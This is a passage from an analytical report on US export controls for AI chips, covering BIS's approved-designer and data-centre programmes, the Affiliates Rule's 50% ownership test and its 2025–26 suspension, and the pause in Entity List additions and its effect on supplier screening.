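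The Singapore case involved 917 servers, but many of them may have held fewer or cheaper chips than the eight-chip servers in the Reuters filing. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts their total value at more than $100 million, or about $109,000 each, while the servers in the filing were valued at up to $450,000 each. The authorities also do not claim that all 917 contained Nvidia processors.

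The Blaze also cites Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who says that published Chinese models carry a trace of the type of chip that trained them, and that four laboratories used Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, this would not show how many Blackwell chips entered China, because a laboratory could have rented them abroad.

All these estimates cover only chips brought into China. They leave out the millions of chips that TSMC allegedly made for Huawei's processors, which may have added a comparable amount of computing power.

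### Approved chip designers

In January 2025 BIS changed what foundries have to establish about their customers. Until then its main technical warning sign, Red Flag 19, was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. BIS had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. A designer could misstate a chip's performance, or have the foundry make a modest chip and another company package it into something more powerful.

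The new rule starts from facts that the foundry can check. It presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip, whatever the customer says about it. A foundry always knows which process it is using. The 2025 version of the rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer was "approved", meaning that BIS had put it on a published list after a committee of several agencies reviewed its application, or "authorised", meaning that it met published criteria without being on the list.
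- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion.
- A packaging company on a separate BIS list confirmed the same thing.

If none of these applied, the foundry had to treat the chip as controlled and get a licence where one was required.

Under this rule, a buyer no longer passes simply because its name is missing from a list. TSMC would not have had to discover a link between Sophgo and Huawei. Because Sophgo was a Chinese company that BIS had not approved, TSMC would have had to either confirm a low transistor count or apply for a licence.

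Authorised status is more exposed to front companies, because it depends heavily on where the designer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Companies in Taiwan and in countries that are mostly US allies can qualify. Those countries include several where Findley, Nielson and Sharman found company formation firms particularly lax. A designer set up in Britain by a hidden Chinese owner would not meet the criteria, but the foundry would know that only if it found the owner. BIS reduced this risk by requiring foundries to vet newer customers more closely and report on their orders.

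The licence requirement for foundries was meant to apply worldwide, but it relied on a provision of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. The November 2026 rule on renting out advanced chips restored the worldwide requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS also cut back the other ways of overcoming the presumption.

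Israel is the most prominent country affected. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered there cannot be authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them. The rule applies based on where a company is headquartered, not where its engineers work. Nvidia's large design operation in Israel belongs to an American company, but an independent Israeli start-up making similar products must apply for approval or wait for its foundry to get a licence. A start-up that misses its production slot may lose months, even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

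### Approved data centres

BIS had already tried a similar approach with data centres. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which began on 2 October 2024. Suppliers could ship advanced chips to an approved operator without a separate licence for each order. The programme was open to data centres in countries where such chips needed a licence, except China and the other arms-embargoed countries.

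An operator had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and disclose any dealings with organisations on the main US restricted-party lists. It also described its networks, its security, its controls on staff access and how much computing power each use required. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application. Their decision depended partly on whether the host government had given assurances about safe use of the technology.

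Once approved, the operator had to report every six months which chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them, how it was using the computing power, and who its customers were. US officials could inspect the site. The conditions of approval could also cap the computing power available to customers from countries of concern.

Such reports would have made it harder to hide a resale like the one alleged against Aperia. Within six months, the operator would have had to either report that 917 servers were gone or lie to the US government and risk an inspection. But at the time BIS did not require licences for most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, so Aperia had no need to join. An approved list gives buyers a reason to submit to vetting only if being left off it puts them at a disadvantage.

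The programme also shifted part of the problem from buyers to the customers who rent computing power from them. A front company among those customers would appear in the customer list as an ordinary business name, and officials would still have to find out who owned it. They would at least have the name, which BIS does not get when a supplier screens a customer privately and approves the order.

The November 2026 rule abolished the programme after about two years, along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule's system for data centres. The same rule still uses approved lists for the United Arab Emirates. Advanced chips going there require a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved companies.

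### Comparing the errors

In the earlier example of a supplier with 10,000 customers, perfect matching against a list of banned parties let four front companies through but turned away no honest customers. The supplier could instead sell only to approved customers. If 95% of the honest ones are approved and vetting catches half the front companies, two front companies still get through, and about 500 honest customers lose their supplier or have to wait.

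That trade-off may be worthwhile for the most advanced chips if the two extra refusals keep thousands of processors out of a prohibited laboratory, though it would not be for laptops. Approvals also take officials' time, but the workload is manageable because few companies design chips for the most advanced processes or run very large data centres. It would also be manageable for the largest cloud customers that Egan and Heim discuss.

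People also notice one kind of error sooner than the other. An Israeli designer that cannot get its chips made will complain at once, as will its investors and government. A front company that gets what it wants has good reason to keep quiet. These two cases came to light only through a teardown, an anonymous tip-off and a set of loan filings, in some instances long after delivery. Officials who judge the lists by the complaints they receive will therefore tend to think that approved lists are too strict and banned lists are working well.

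An approval can also become outdated. Nvidia's public list of cloud partners included Aperia until some time after the arrests, so a supplier who relied on the list before then would have been wrongly reassured. The half-yearly reports and inspections in the data centre programme were meant to catch this kind of change, but BIS removed them, along with other provisions, in November 2026.

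## The Affiliates Rule and customers owned by listed parties

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added 37 parties in March 2023, including Inspur Group, the parent of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US government accused the group of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation. But American companies also sold to Inspur Group's subsidiaries. According to FBC News, one subsidiary, publicly traded in China, had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021, and the group was the world's third-largest supplier of data centre servers. BIS did not list that subsidiary and five others until March 2025.

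A distributor that searched the Entity List for "Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co., Ltd." between those dates would have found no entry. A looser search would probably have matched Inspur Group, because the two names share an unusual word. A reviewer would then have seen that they were separate companies, which was a good reason to clear the alert under the rules of the time. BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard, under which a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal person. The distributor needed a licence only if it knew the goods were going on to the parent, or if the goods required one for China anyway, as the most advanced AI chips did.

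Reuters (2023) reported that even Nvidia and AMD were trying to work out whether they had to stop selling to Inspur's units, and that the Commerce Department was reviewing the entry. DIGITIMES's *Supply chain braces for impact from Inspur blacklisting* cites industry sources who described shipments at the time as normal.

The March 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists five Inspur subsidiaries under China and one under Taiwan. The Commerce Department accused them of helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to Fidelity's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that some of the six had been used to bypass the restrictions on their parent. Some of the trade in those two years may have been evasion, but selling an uncontrolled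 part to a subsidiary that kept it was lawful.

### What the rule covers

Six months later, BIS extended its restrictions beyond the companies named on its lists. The Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) and effective from 29 September 2025, restricts any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. Listed parties are those on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or, under certain programmes, the Treasury's sanctions list. BIS took the 50% test from the Treasury's sanctions rules.

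Suppliers have to add together the stakes of all these owners, even if the owners are unrelated and on different lists. A company that meets the test also counts as a restricted owner, so the restrictions pass down a chain of subsidiaries.

If a customer's owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the customer. In BIS's example, exports to Company A require a licence for all items subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Exports to Company B require a licence only for items on the control list, and BIS reviews applications case by case. If A owns 35% of a customer and B owns 15%, A's restrictions apply to the customer, as they would if the stakes were reversed. A licence exception open to only one of the owners is not available for the customer.

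The Affiliates Rule also extends a company's listing to its branches in other countries. If BIS lists a company under China, for example, the listing also covers its sales office in Malaysia, which it normally would not have done before the rule.

The rule excludes companies formed in the United States, even those wholly owned by a listed party. Ownership would therefore not make the Delaware subsidiary in the earlier cloud example a restricted party, although the subsidiary would need a licence to export restricted goods to its owner. BIS also excluded companies whose owners appear only on the Unverified List. The Entity List includes some addresses used by company formation and logistics firms, but a company does not become restricted merely because its parent is registered at one of them.

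A separate test for advanced chips is already based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Affiliates Rule makes the most difference for less tightly controlled goods and for customers that several companies own jointly.

### Working out the percentage

If one listed party owns 30% of a customer and another owns 20%, together they own 50% and the rule applies. If the second party owns 19%, the total is 49% and the customer is not automatically restricted. The supplier therefore needs exact figures, since a source that rounds to whole numbers would report 49.6% as 50%.

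BIS regards significant minority ownership by a listed party, such as a 49% stake, as a red flag, and it expects the supplier to make sure that the goods are not meant for that owner. If the supplier resolves this doubt, it can ship without a licence, but at 50% it needs a licence if the listed owners would need one.

BIS tests each company in an ownership chain in turn, a method that Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) compares to a light switch. Suppose a listed party owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the customer. The listed party's 60% stake is over the threshold, so BIS treats the holding company as restricted. The customer is then restricted too, because a restricted company owns half of it, even though the listed party's economic interest in the customer is only 30%.

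Now suppose the listed party owns 40% of a holding company that owns all of the customer. The listed party's economic interest in the customer is larger, at 40%, but its stake in the holding company is below the threshold. If no other listed party has a stake, neither company is automatically restricted. The supplier should still treat the 40% holding as a red flag.

Davis Polk gives a harder example, in which listed company A owns 49% of company B. B owns 60% of the customer, and A owns the other 40% directly. Multiplying A's share of B by B's share of the customer, then adding A's direct stake, gives A about 69%. Under the Treasury's method, however, the customer is not blocked, because B falls just short of the threshold and only A's direct 40% is counted. Davis Polk expects BIS to follow the same method but notes that BIS's published answers do not explicitly say so. Suppliers with such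 a customer would be relying on an inference, even though the rule's text refers to "indirect" ownership.

Control of the board does not count towards the 50%. A listed party might own 35% of a customer and appoint most of its directors without bringing it under the rule. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, BIS treats overlapping boards and other signs of control as red flags. A supplier also may not sell to a customer it has reason to know is a front for a listed party, whatever the shareholdings.

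BIS added Red Flag 29 to its KYC guidance for the remaining case, where a customer has a listed shareholder but the supplier cannot determine the size of the stake. A supplier that has knowledge of a listed owner has an "affirmative duty" to find out the percentage. If it can't, it must get any licence that the owner would need, unless an exception applies. With most red flags, the supplier can proceed after a satisfactory explanation, but here it must know the percentage.

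Red Flag 29 applies only if the supplier knows about the listed owner. But BIS enforces these restrictions on a strict liability basis, so if a listed party turns out to own half the customer, the supplier has broken the rule even if it didn't know. What the supplier knew affects only the penalty.

### Which records could settle it

Registers of beneficial owners suit this rule poorly because they mainly record individuals, and most parties on the Entity List are organisations. If the state or thousands of people own a listed company, the register may name only a senior manager. The usual reporting threshold is also about 25%, so in the first example a register might record the 30% holder and omit the 20% holder who brings the total to half. An ordinary list of shareholders is often more useful if it is public and the shareholders hold the shares for themselves.

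| Place | What a private supplier can generally see | What it generally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| United States | State company registers, which often omit shareholders; large holdings in companies traded on stock exchanges | The Treasury's register of beneficial owners |
| European Union | Company registers, whose coverage of shareholders varies by country | Registers of beneficial owners, unless it can show a legitimate interest |
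| Singapore | Directors and immediate shareholders, and whether they have declared that they are nominees | The central register of controllers; the people for whom nominees act |
| Hong Kong | Directors, and the shareholders named in a private company's annual return | The register of significant controllers that each company keeps for officials |
| Mainland China | Registered shareholders of limited liability companies | The central register of beneficial owners; many later share transfers in unlisted joint-stock companies |

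The US register was never open to exporters. Since the Treasury narrowed it in March 2025, it has covered only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, and those companies do not have to report American owners. The change matters less for direct customers, because the Affiliates Rule excludes US companies anyway. It could matter if a listed party owned a Delaware company that owned a customer in Singapore. The rule probably covers that customer, because it is foreign and indirectly owned by the listed party, but the supplier would have to trace the ownership through Delaware, which does not publish shareholders.

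In the European Union, the 2022 court ruling ended general public access but still allowed access for people with a legitimate interest. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to set up such access for journalists, campaigners and some others, including businesses that are about to deal with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering or the crimes behind it. A chip reseller might qualify, but it would have to explain how a question about American export controls relates to money laundering or those crimes.

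Ordinary company registers in Europe differ almost as much. Germany publishes the shareholder lists of private limited companies online for free, including each shareholder's percentage. The Dutch register names a private company's shareholder only if there is just one.

China's register of beneficial owners opened in November 2024 to government bodies, and to banks and some other businesses for anti-money-laundering checks, but not to foreign exporters. The public company register is more useful for this rule because it shows which company owns which, but it is in Chinese, and users abroad sometimes have trouble accessing it.

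Suppose the data centre company in the illustrative order is registered in Singapore. The Singapore extract shows that a Hong Kong company owns all its shares. The Hong Kong company's annual return lists two shareholders, a mainland Chinese firm with 55% and a British Virgin Islands company with 45%. The mainland register shows that a party on the Entity List owns 52% of the Chinese firm. Every link from the listed party down to the customer is at least 50%, so the customer is restricted whoever owns the British Virgin Islands company, and the reseller can stop tracing ownership.

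If the two Hong Kong stakes are reversed, so that the mainland firm has 45% and the British Virgin Islands company has 55%, the result depends on who owns the British Virgin Islands company. The reseller has found a large restricted stake, but the islands' company registry does not publish shareholders, so it needs the customer's help to find out whether the rule applies.

Even a record that was accurate when filed may be out of date. A private company in Hong Kong reports its shareholders once a year, so if a listed party buys existing shares the day after the report, the purchase may not appear in the record for almost twelve months.

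### What commercial databases add

Data companies gather register extracts, annual reports and stock exchange filings from many countries, translate the names and work out the chains of ownership. Their services save a reseller from searching three registers in two languages, and can reveal a listed owner several levels up that a search on the customer's name would miss. BIS suggests that suppliers use such services, many of which already calculated ownership for the Treasury's rule.

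Ownership databases are expensive, and not all of them were ready for the change. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) reports that the inclusion of military end users and sanctioned persons may have slowed some providers. A database also has the same faults as its sources. The vendor usually has no more right than the supplier to see a closed registry, and a nominee's name looks like any other shareholder's. Some Chinese business-data services have restricted foreign users in recent years, which makes it harder to keep records of mainland companies current.

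A result of "no listed owner found" can mean that the vendor traced all the shares or that it found almost nothing, so the supplier should ask how much of the ownership the vendor has traced. The supplier can rule out coverage once it has identified unrestricted holders of more than half the shares, even if the other owners are unknown. For example, if unrestricted holders account for 60%, listed parties can own at most 40%, which is below the rule's 50% threshold. If only 45% is traced to unrestricted holders, listed parties could own the other 55%, and the customer could be covered.

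### Is the demand reasonable?

BIS argued that the rule was needed because a listed party can easily set up another company. Under the old standard, each new subsidiary could buy until officials discovered it, gathered evidence and published another listing, which in Inspur's case took two years. The Affiliates Rule would cover a new majority-owned subsidiary from the day it was formed. BIS also argued that the extra work should be manageable because suppliers already had to check ownership for the Treasury's sanctions.

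That comparison is only partly convincing, because BIS applied the Treasury's familiar method to many more owners, including large Chinese groups with subsidiaries and joint ventures around the world. A company that had checked customers mainly for Russian or Iranian owners would have had to learn about a different set of corporate structures.

The main objection is that the rule makes suppliers liable for facts they can't obtain. BIS acknowledged "limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions" but still imposed strict liability and said that suppliers have an affirmative responsibility to know who owns their foreign customers. ArentFox Schiff points out that BIS did not explain how much checking it expects when nothing suggests a listed owner. A small exporter could pay for an ownership database, find no listed owner, and still break the rule.

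In doubtful cases, BIS expects the supplier to apply for a licence. The supplier names the listed owner, describes its checks and explains why it could not determine the percentage owned. If BIS concludes that listed parties own less than half, it returns the application because no licence is required, which in effect gives the supplier an official finding. This makes sensible use of the government's better information, but Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warned that the backlog at BIS could make the process impractical. ArentFox Schiff also asked what would happen if BIS could not determine the percentage either.

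BIS expected the rule to produce 245 more licence applications a year and 35 requests from affiliates to be excluded from an owner's listing. Those numbers seem low if suppliers were to apply whenever a listed party's share was unclear. BIS may have assumed that most would turn the customer away instead. Its figures leave out any sales lost that way and the cost of checking customers who turn out to have no listed owner.

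Suppliers can also ask the customer for a certified shareholder list and a promise to report changes. The customer normally knows its own shareholders and has a reason to cooperate because it wants the goods. The evidence it provides may be false, but a refusal to provide any is also useful information. A reseller supplying 1,024 AI chips, worth tens of millions of dollars, can reasonably insist on these documents and refuse the sale without them. The objection is much stronger for a firm that ships thousands of inexpensive parts, because tracing one buyer's owners could cost more than the profit on the sale.

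Others might object that the rule is too narrow, because a listed party can sell shares until it holds 49% and keep control through the board. Inspur Group owned only about a third of its main server company, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, according to that company's annual reports. Unless other listed parties owned enough of the rest to bring the total to 50%, the Affiliates Rule would not have restricted the server company automatically in 2023, and BIS would still have had to list it by name.

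A lower threshold would catch more such companies, and BIS asked for comments on whether to adopt one. But suppliers would then have to trace smaller stakes, which the available records often omit. BIS can still individually list a company that is less than 50% owned by listed parties, which is probably the better approach for a large, well-known business like Inspur's. The automatic rule is more useful against small new subsidiaries, which are numerous and cheap to replace.

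### The suspension

The rule was in force for six weeks. At a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending its new export controls on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq (2026). National Law Review (2025) reports that China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension in a television interview before BIS published anything.

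BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and set it to return automatically the next day. Although the suspension was part of a deal with China over minerals, it applied to affiliates of listed parties everywhere (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, 2025). It therefore also covered subsidiaries of listed Russian companies, though other restrictions could still apply to them.

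In late September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would continue through 10 January 2027. BIS extended the suspension to the same date in a rule published on 9 November, the last day of the original period. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the Affiliates Rule unchanged and set aside the public comments on it for later rulemaking.

BIS had justified the rule as necessary for national security, and the suspension notice doesn't withdraw that judgement. The government evidently thought that access to rare earths was worth the risk for a time. During the suspension, BIS can restrict a listed party's separate subsidiaries only by naming them individually, and it paused new listings over much the same period. Suppliers also can't tell whether to prepare for the rule's return in January or for another extension. National Law Review predicts that the rule will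 remain a bargaining tool even if it returns on schedule.

### What suppliers must do until January

While the suspension lasts, a foreign customer is not restricted just because a party on the Entity List owns half of it. The supplier must still search the lists by name, follow any licence requirement that applies to the goods or their destination, and investigate signs that the customer is buying for a listed owner. The Treasury's own 50% rule remains in force.

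Lawyers disagree about whether Red Flag 29 still applies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells exporters that its duty continues regardless of the suspension, but does not explain why. ArentFox Schiff had noticed a possible reason a year earlier. The 2025 suspension notice listed the instructions that would take effect in November 2026, but omitted the original rule's instruction 2, which added Red Flag 29.

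Those numbers run up to 29, but the original rule had only 17 instructions, so they most likely refer to the suspension notice's own instructions for restoring the text. The notice also expressly suspends the amendments to part 732 of the EAR, which contains the KYC guidance and Red Flag 29. Baker McKenzie reads it as suspending every change the rule made, and National Law Review advises companies to have procedures for Red Flag 29 ready by January. The text supports their reading better than Crowell & Moring's.

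The dispute matters for a supplier that knows a customer has a listed shareholder but doesn't know the size of its stake. If Red Flag 29 applies, the supplier must find out the percentage or get any licence that the shareholder would need. If Red Flag 29 is suspended, the supplier can go ahead once it has good grounds to believe that the goods will stay with the customer. A cautious supplier would try to find out the percentage either way, because it will need it for any delivery after the rule returns.

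The immediate practical problem is deliveries agreed before the date but due after it. When the rule first took effect, BIS gave goods already in transit a month to arrive, but did not exempt goods that were only under contract. A reseller that agrees in December to deliver servers in February could need a licence for a customer it was free to supply when it signed. National Law Review recommends checking now that contracts require customers to report ownership changes and allow the supplier to hold or cancel a shipment.

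## The pause in additions to the Entity List, October 2025 to November 2026

BIS added no companies to the Entity List between 8 October 2025 and 23 November 2026, a period that included the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. By the end of the pause, officials had reportedly approved more than 100 Chinese companies for the list but had not published the entries. A supplier who searched the list for one of these companies found no match, just as they would for an honest business.

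### From proposal to publication

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. A Commerce official chairs the committee, and its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure.

Any member agency can propose a company by writing to the chair, who circulates the proposal. The committee must vote within 30 days unless every member agrees to wait. Adding a company takes a majority, which is three votes whether four or five agencies take part, so Commerce can be outvoted. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the President.

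The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) gives the standard for listing as reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can therefore list a company without proof of a crime, including for what it may do in the future.

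Once the committee has decided, the listing still has to be published in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. The chair passes the decision to BIS, which drafts the entry. The decision counts as every agency's consent to publish, and BIS does not have to ask for public comments. The procedure sets no deadline for this last step, so the Commerce Department can delay a listing that the other departments have voted for without appealing to anyone.

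Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about the pause in November 2026. He said several departments had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*.

Suppose the committee votes on 1 November to list an electronics distributor in Shenzhen. A supplier that searches for the distributor on 2 November finds nothing. The supplier can usually ship ordinary parts lawfully, unless it has another reason for concern. If BIS publishes the entry a year later, the supplier will have sold lawfully for a year to a company that the government had already decided to restrict.

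### More than thirteen months without additions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been adding companies to the Entity List regularly. It added about 80 in March 2025, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, and another 32 in September, according to Mondaq. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the last batch before the pause, took effect on 8 October and added 26 entities and three addresses. Of those 29 entries, 19 were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates.

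The next additions came 411 days later. BIS could still publish changes to the list during that time, since it removed a company on 10 November 2025.

Reuters reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved adding the memory chip maker CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the entries. The report, which Republic World carried as *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*, cited two people familiar with the matter. One source said at least 75 of the waiting companies were in AI modelling, advanced chip production or chipmaking equipment.

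A senior State Department official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain advanced American chips. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek or CXMT for comment. A third source described dozens of other Chinese companies that officials had identified in 2025 as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. BIS had not listed those companies either.

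The sources attributed the halt to relations with China. They said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions. BIS did not directly answer questions about why it had published no additions, and would not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT. It said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis" against bad actors.

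Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the pause was already the longest in more than a decade. He compared the list to whack-a-mole, because officials have to keep adding companies as new ones appear, and thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said the pause showed that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool.

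Their criticism is reasonable, but neither man gave an example of a shipment that an earlier listing would have stopped. The account of the backlog also rests on anonymous sources. Later reporting supports the explanation more than it supports the numbers. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* cites an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly blocked action against companies suspected of diverting chips. The White House and Lutnick's spokesperson did not immediately respond. President Trump then defended Lutnick over Megaspeed, saying that without a delay "you could have a blow-up with China".

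The pause ended on 23 November 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names all seven, which do not include DeepSeek or CXMT. By the following day, there was no sign that BIS had listed either company separately. Most or all of the backlog probably remains, because Reuters described the waiting companies as Chinese and BIS put all seven new entries under Southeast Asian countries. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the backlog directly, because most of the names are not public.

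### What suppliers could learn without the list

DeepSeek's absence from the Entity List does fairly little harm to screening. The company is famous and officials have publicly accused it, so a chip supplier would hardly need the list to notice an order in its name.

According to Republic World, the backlog included several Chinese firms that officials had linked to Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. One source said that listing such companies was even more important to American suppliers, who might not know what kind of business they were dealing with. A supplier can learn little from a distributor's plain name and small website, and a seller of inexpensive parts may check only the Entity List.

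A careful supplier had some other signals during the pause:

- **Controls based on headquarters.** The headquarters test for advanced AI chips applies whether or not BIS has listed the buyer, so DeepSeek could not lawfully buy H100s without a licence at any point in the pause. A listing would have extended the requirement to everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary parts and software. It would also have made refusal much more likely. As Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out, a licence requirement is not a ban, but BIS reviews applications for a company like Megaspeed with a presumption of denial.
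- **The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.** The Defense Department put CXMT on this list under President Biden and again in June 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*, the June version also added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The list bars companies from doing business with the US military and does not restrict exports to them. It is nevertheless a warning about possible military use, which a supplier would find hard to ignore under the EAR's definition of knowledge. The Consolidated Screening List does not include it, so suppliers have to look it up separately.
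- **Letters from BIS.** The committee can have BIS inform a supplier individually that it needs a licence, instead of publishing an entry. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, weeks before BIS published the general rule. Such a letter binds the firm that receives it. A competitor without one may know nothing and take the order.
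- **Press reports.** Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter dated 13 October 2025 asking the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed on the strength of a newspaper report. That was 13 months before BIS listed the company, so a supplier that searched the news would have had plenty of warning.

These substitutes work best for large companies. Journalists investigate buyers of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and most of the companies named from the June Pentagon list are household names in China. A small reseller in Malaysia that secretly supplies a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to appear in press reports or on the Pentagon list, and the headquarters test will not catch it if its owners and offices are outside China. A company screening that reseller can then rely only on red flags and its own files.

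### Coverage and delay

The effect on screening depends on how much of the problem the list covers. Take "prohibited customers" to mean all those whom officials have decided to restrict, or would restrict if they knew enough, even though some sales to unlisted ones are lawful. A supplier that relies on name searches catches this share of them:

share caught = share already listed × share of listed names that the software matches

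If BIS has listed 60% of prohibited customers and the software recognises 95% of the listed names, the supplier catches 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, of prohibited customers. Better software could raise that share to at most 60%, whereas BIS could raise it to up to 95% by listing the missing customers.

| Prohibited customers listed | Listed names matched | Prohibited customers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 57% |
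| 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

Perfect software would add only three percentage points, while publishing half of the missing entries would add 19. These figures assume that companies keep ordering under their listed names. Some would switch to front companies, so both gains would be smaller in practice. Even perfect software could not catch more than the 60% that BIS had listed.

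A pause also makes existing screening less effective because new prohibited companies keep appearing, which is Luck's whack-a-mole problem. Suppose there are 1,000 prohibited companies and BIS has listed 600 of them. If 20 new ones appear each month and BIS adds none, there are 1,260 after 13 months. The list's coverage falls from 60% to 48%, and a supplier using the same software catches 45% of prohibited companies instead of 57%.

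The number of chips that reach a prohibited buyer depends on how quickly an unlisted company buys them. Suppose a Malaysian reseller passes 40 eight-chip servers, or 320 chips, to a prohibited laboratory each month. If BIS lists the reseller three months after the committee's vote, the laboratory receives 960 chips before the listing. If BIS takes 13 months, the laboratory receives 4,160, which is 3,200 more and about four times the illustrative order of 1,024.

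The delay does not account for all of those chips. If the reseller could have replaced half its purchases through front companies after a listing, the delay accounts for only 1,600. Some companies in the backlog may also have bought little from American suppliers, and Reuters gave no purchase figures for them, so the total effect of the pause is unknown. The calculation still shows why the publication date matters as much as the decision to list.

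### Reasons to hold an entry back

The argument that the pause was a bargaining measure starts with the October 2025 trade truce, since new listings might have led China to bring back its controls on rare earths. China also uses listings to bargain. In April 2025 it added 11 American entities to its "unreliable entity list", barring them from trade with China and new investment there. On 9 November 2026, the day BIS extended the Affiliates Rule's suspension, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported a further two-month suspension of such measures.

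This is the best explanation for the length of the halt. The timing fits, Reuters' sources gave the same reason, and Trump's defence of Lutnick comes close to confirming it. But it does not explain why BIS also stopped listing companies outside China. Three of the September 2025 additions were in Turkey, and Mondaq notes that Turkish firms were listed for diverting American goods to Russia. Similar listings a few months later seem unlikely to have endangered a minerals agreement with China. Reuters also reported that BIS was more broadly unable to act or issue new rules, which may partly explain the wider halt.

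The Pentagon's actions suggest that the government could have listed more Chinese companies than it did. The Pentagon released its own list in February 2026 and withdrew it immediately, ahead of Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. In June, the month after the summit, it published a longer list that included some of China's best-known companies. That list has weaker commercial effects than the Entity List, so China may have found it easier to tolerate. Still, BIS could have tried adding the small distributors in its backlog. China would probably have cared less about them than about DeepSeek, and suppliers most needed those names.

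A mistaken entry can immediately cut a company off from American suppliers, and the last batch before the pause contained a clear example. On 8 October 2025 BIS listed a Chinese subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor, along with a Hong Kong company and six supposed aliases of that company. BIS said it had traced American components in drones used by Iran-backed groups to sales tied to the listed companies. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Arrow's affiliates by letter within ten days. Arrow said that the six aliases were its affiliates but that the Hong Kong company was not.

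BIS removed the subsidiary and the aliases from the public list on 10 November. For more than three weeks before that, the list had shown restrictions that the government had already told Arrow no longer applied. BIS attributed the removal to new information about how the companies were related and to their promises of better compliance, so it did not quite admit an error.

Arrow had $28 billion in sales in 2024. A small foreign company could hardly expect such a quick correction. Removal requires the committee's unanimous agreement, so one agency can hold it up, and the listed company cannot use the ordinary EAR appeals process. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which BIS listed in March 2025 for allegedly developing AI models and chips for military purposes, called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis".

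The risk of mistakes is a good reason to check names and relationships carefully before voting, and it might justify pulling a few entries for another look after the Arrow case. But it cannot plausibly explain why BIS held back listings for more than 100 companies for over a year, especially when BIS could correct an entry by letter in ten days.

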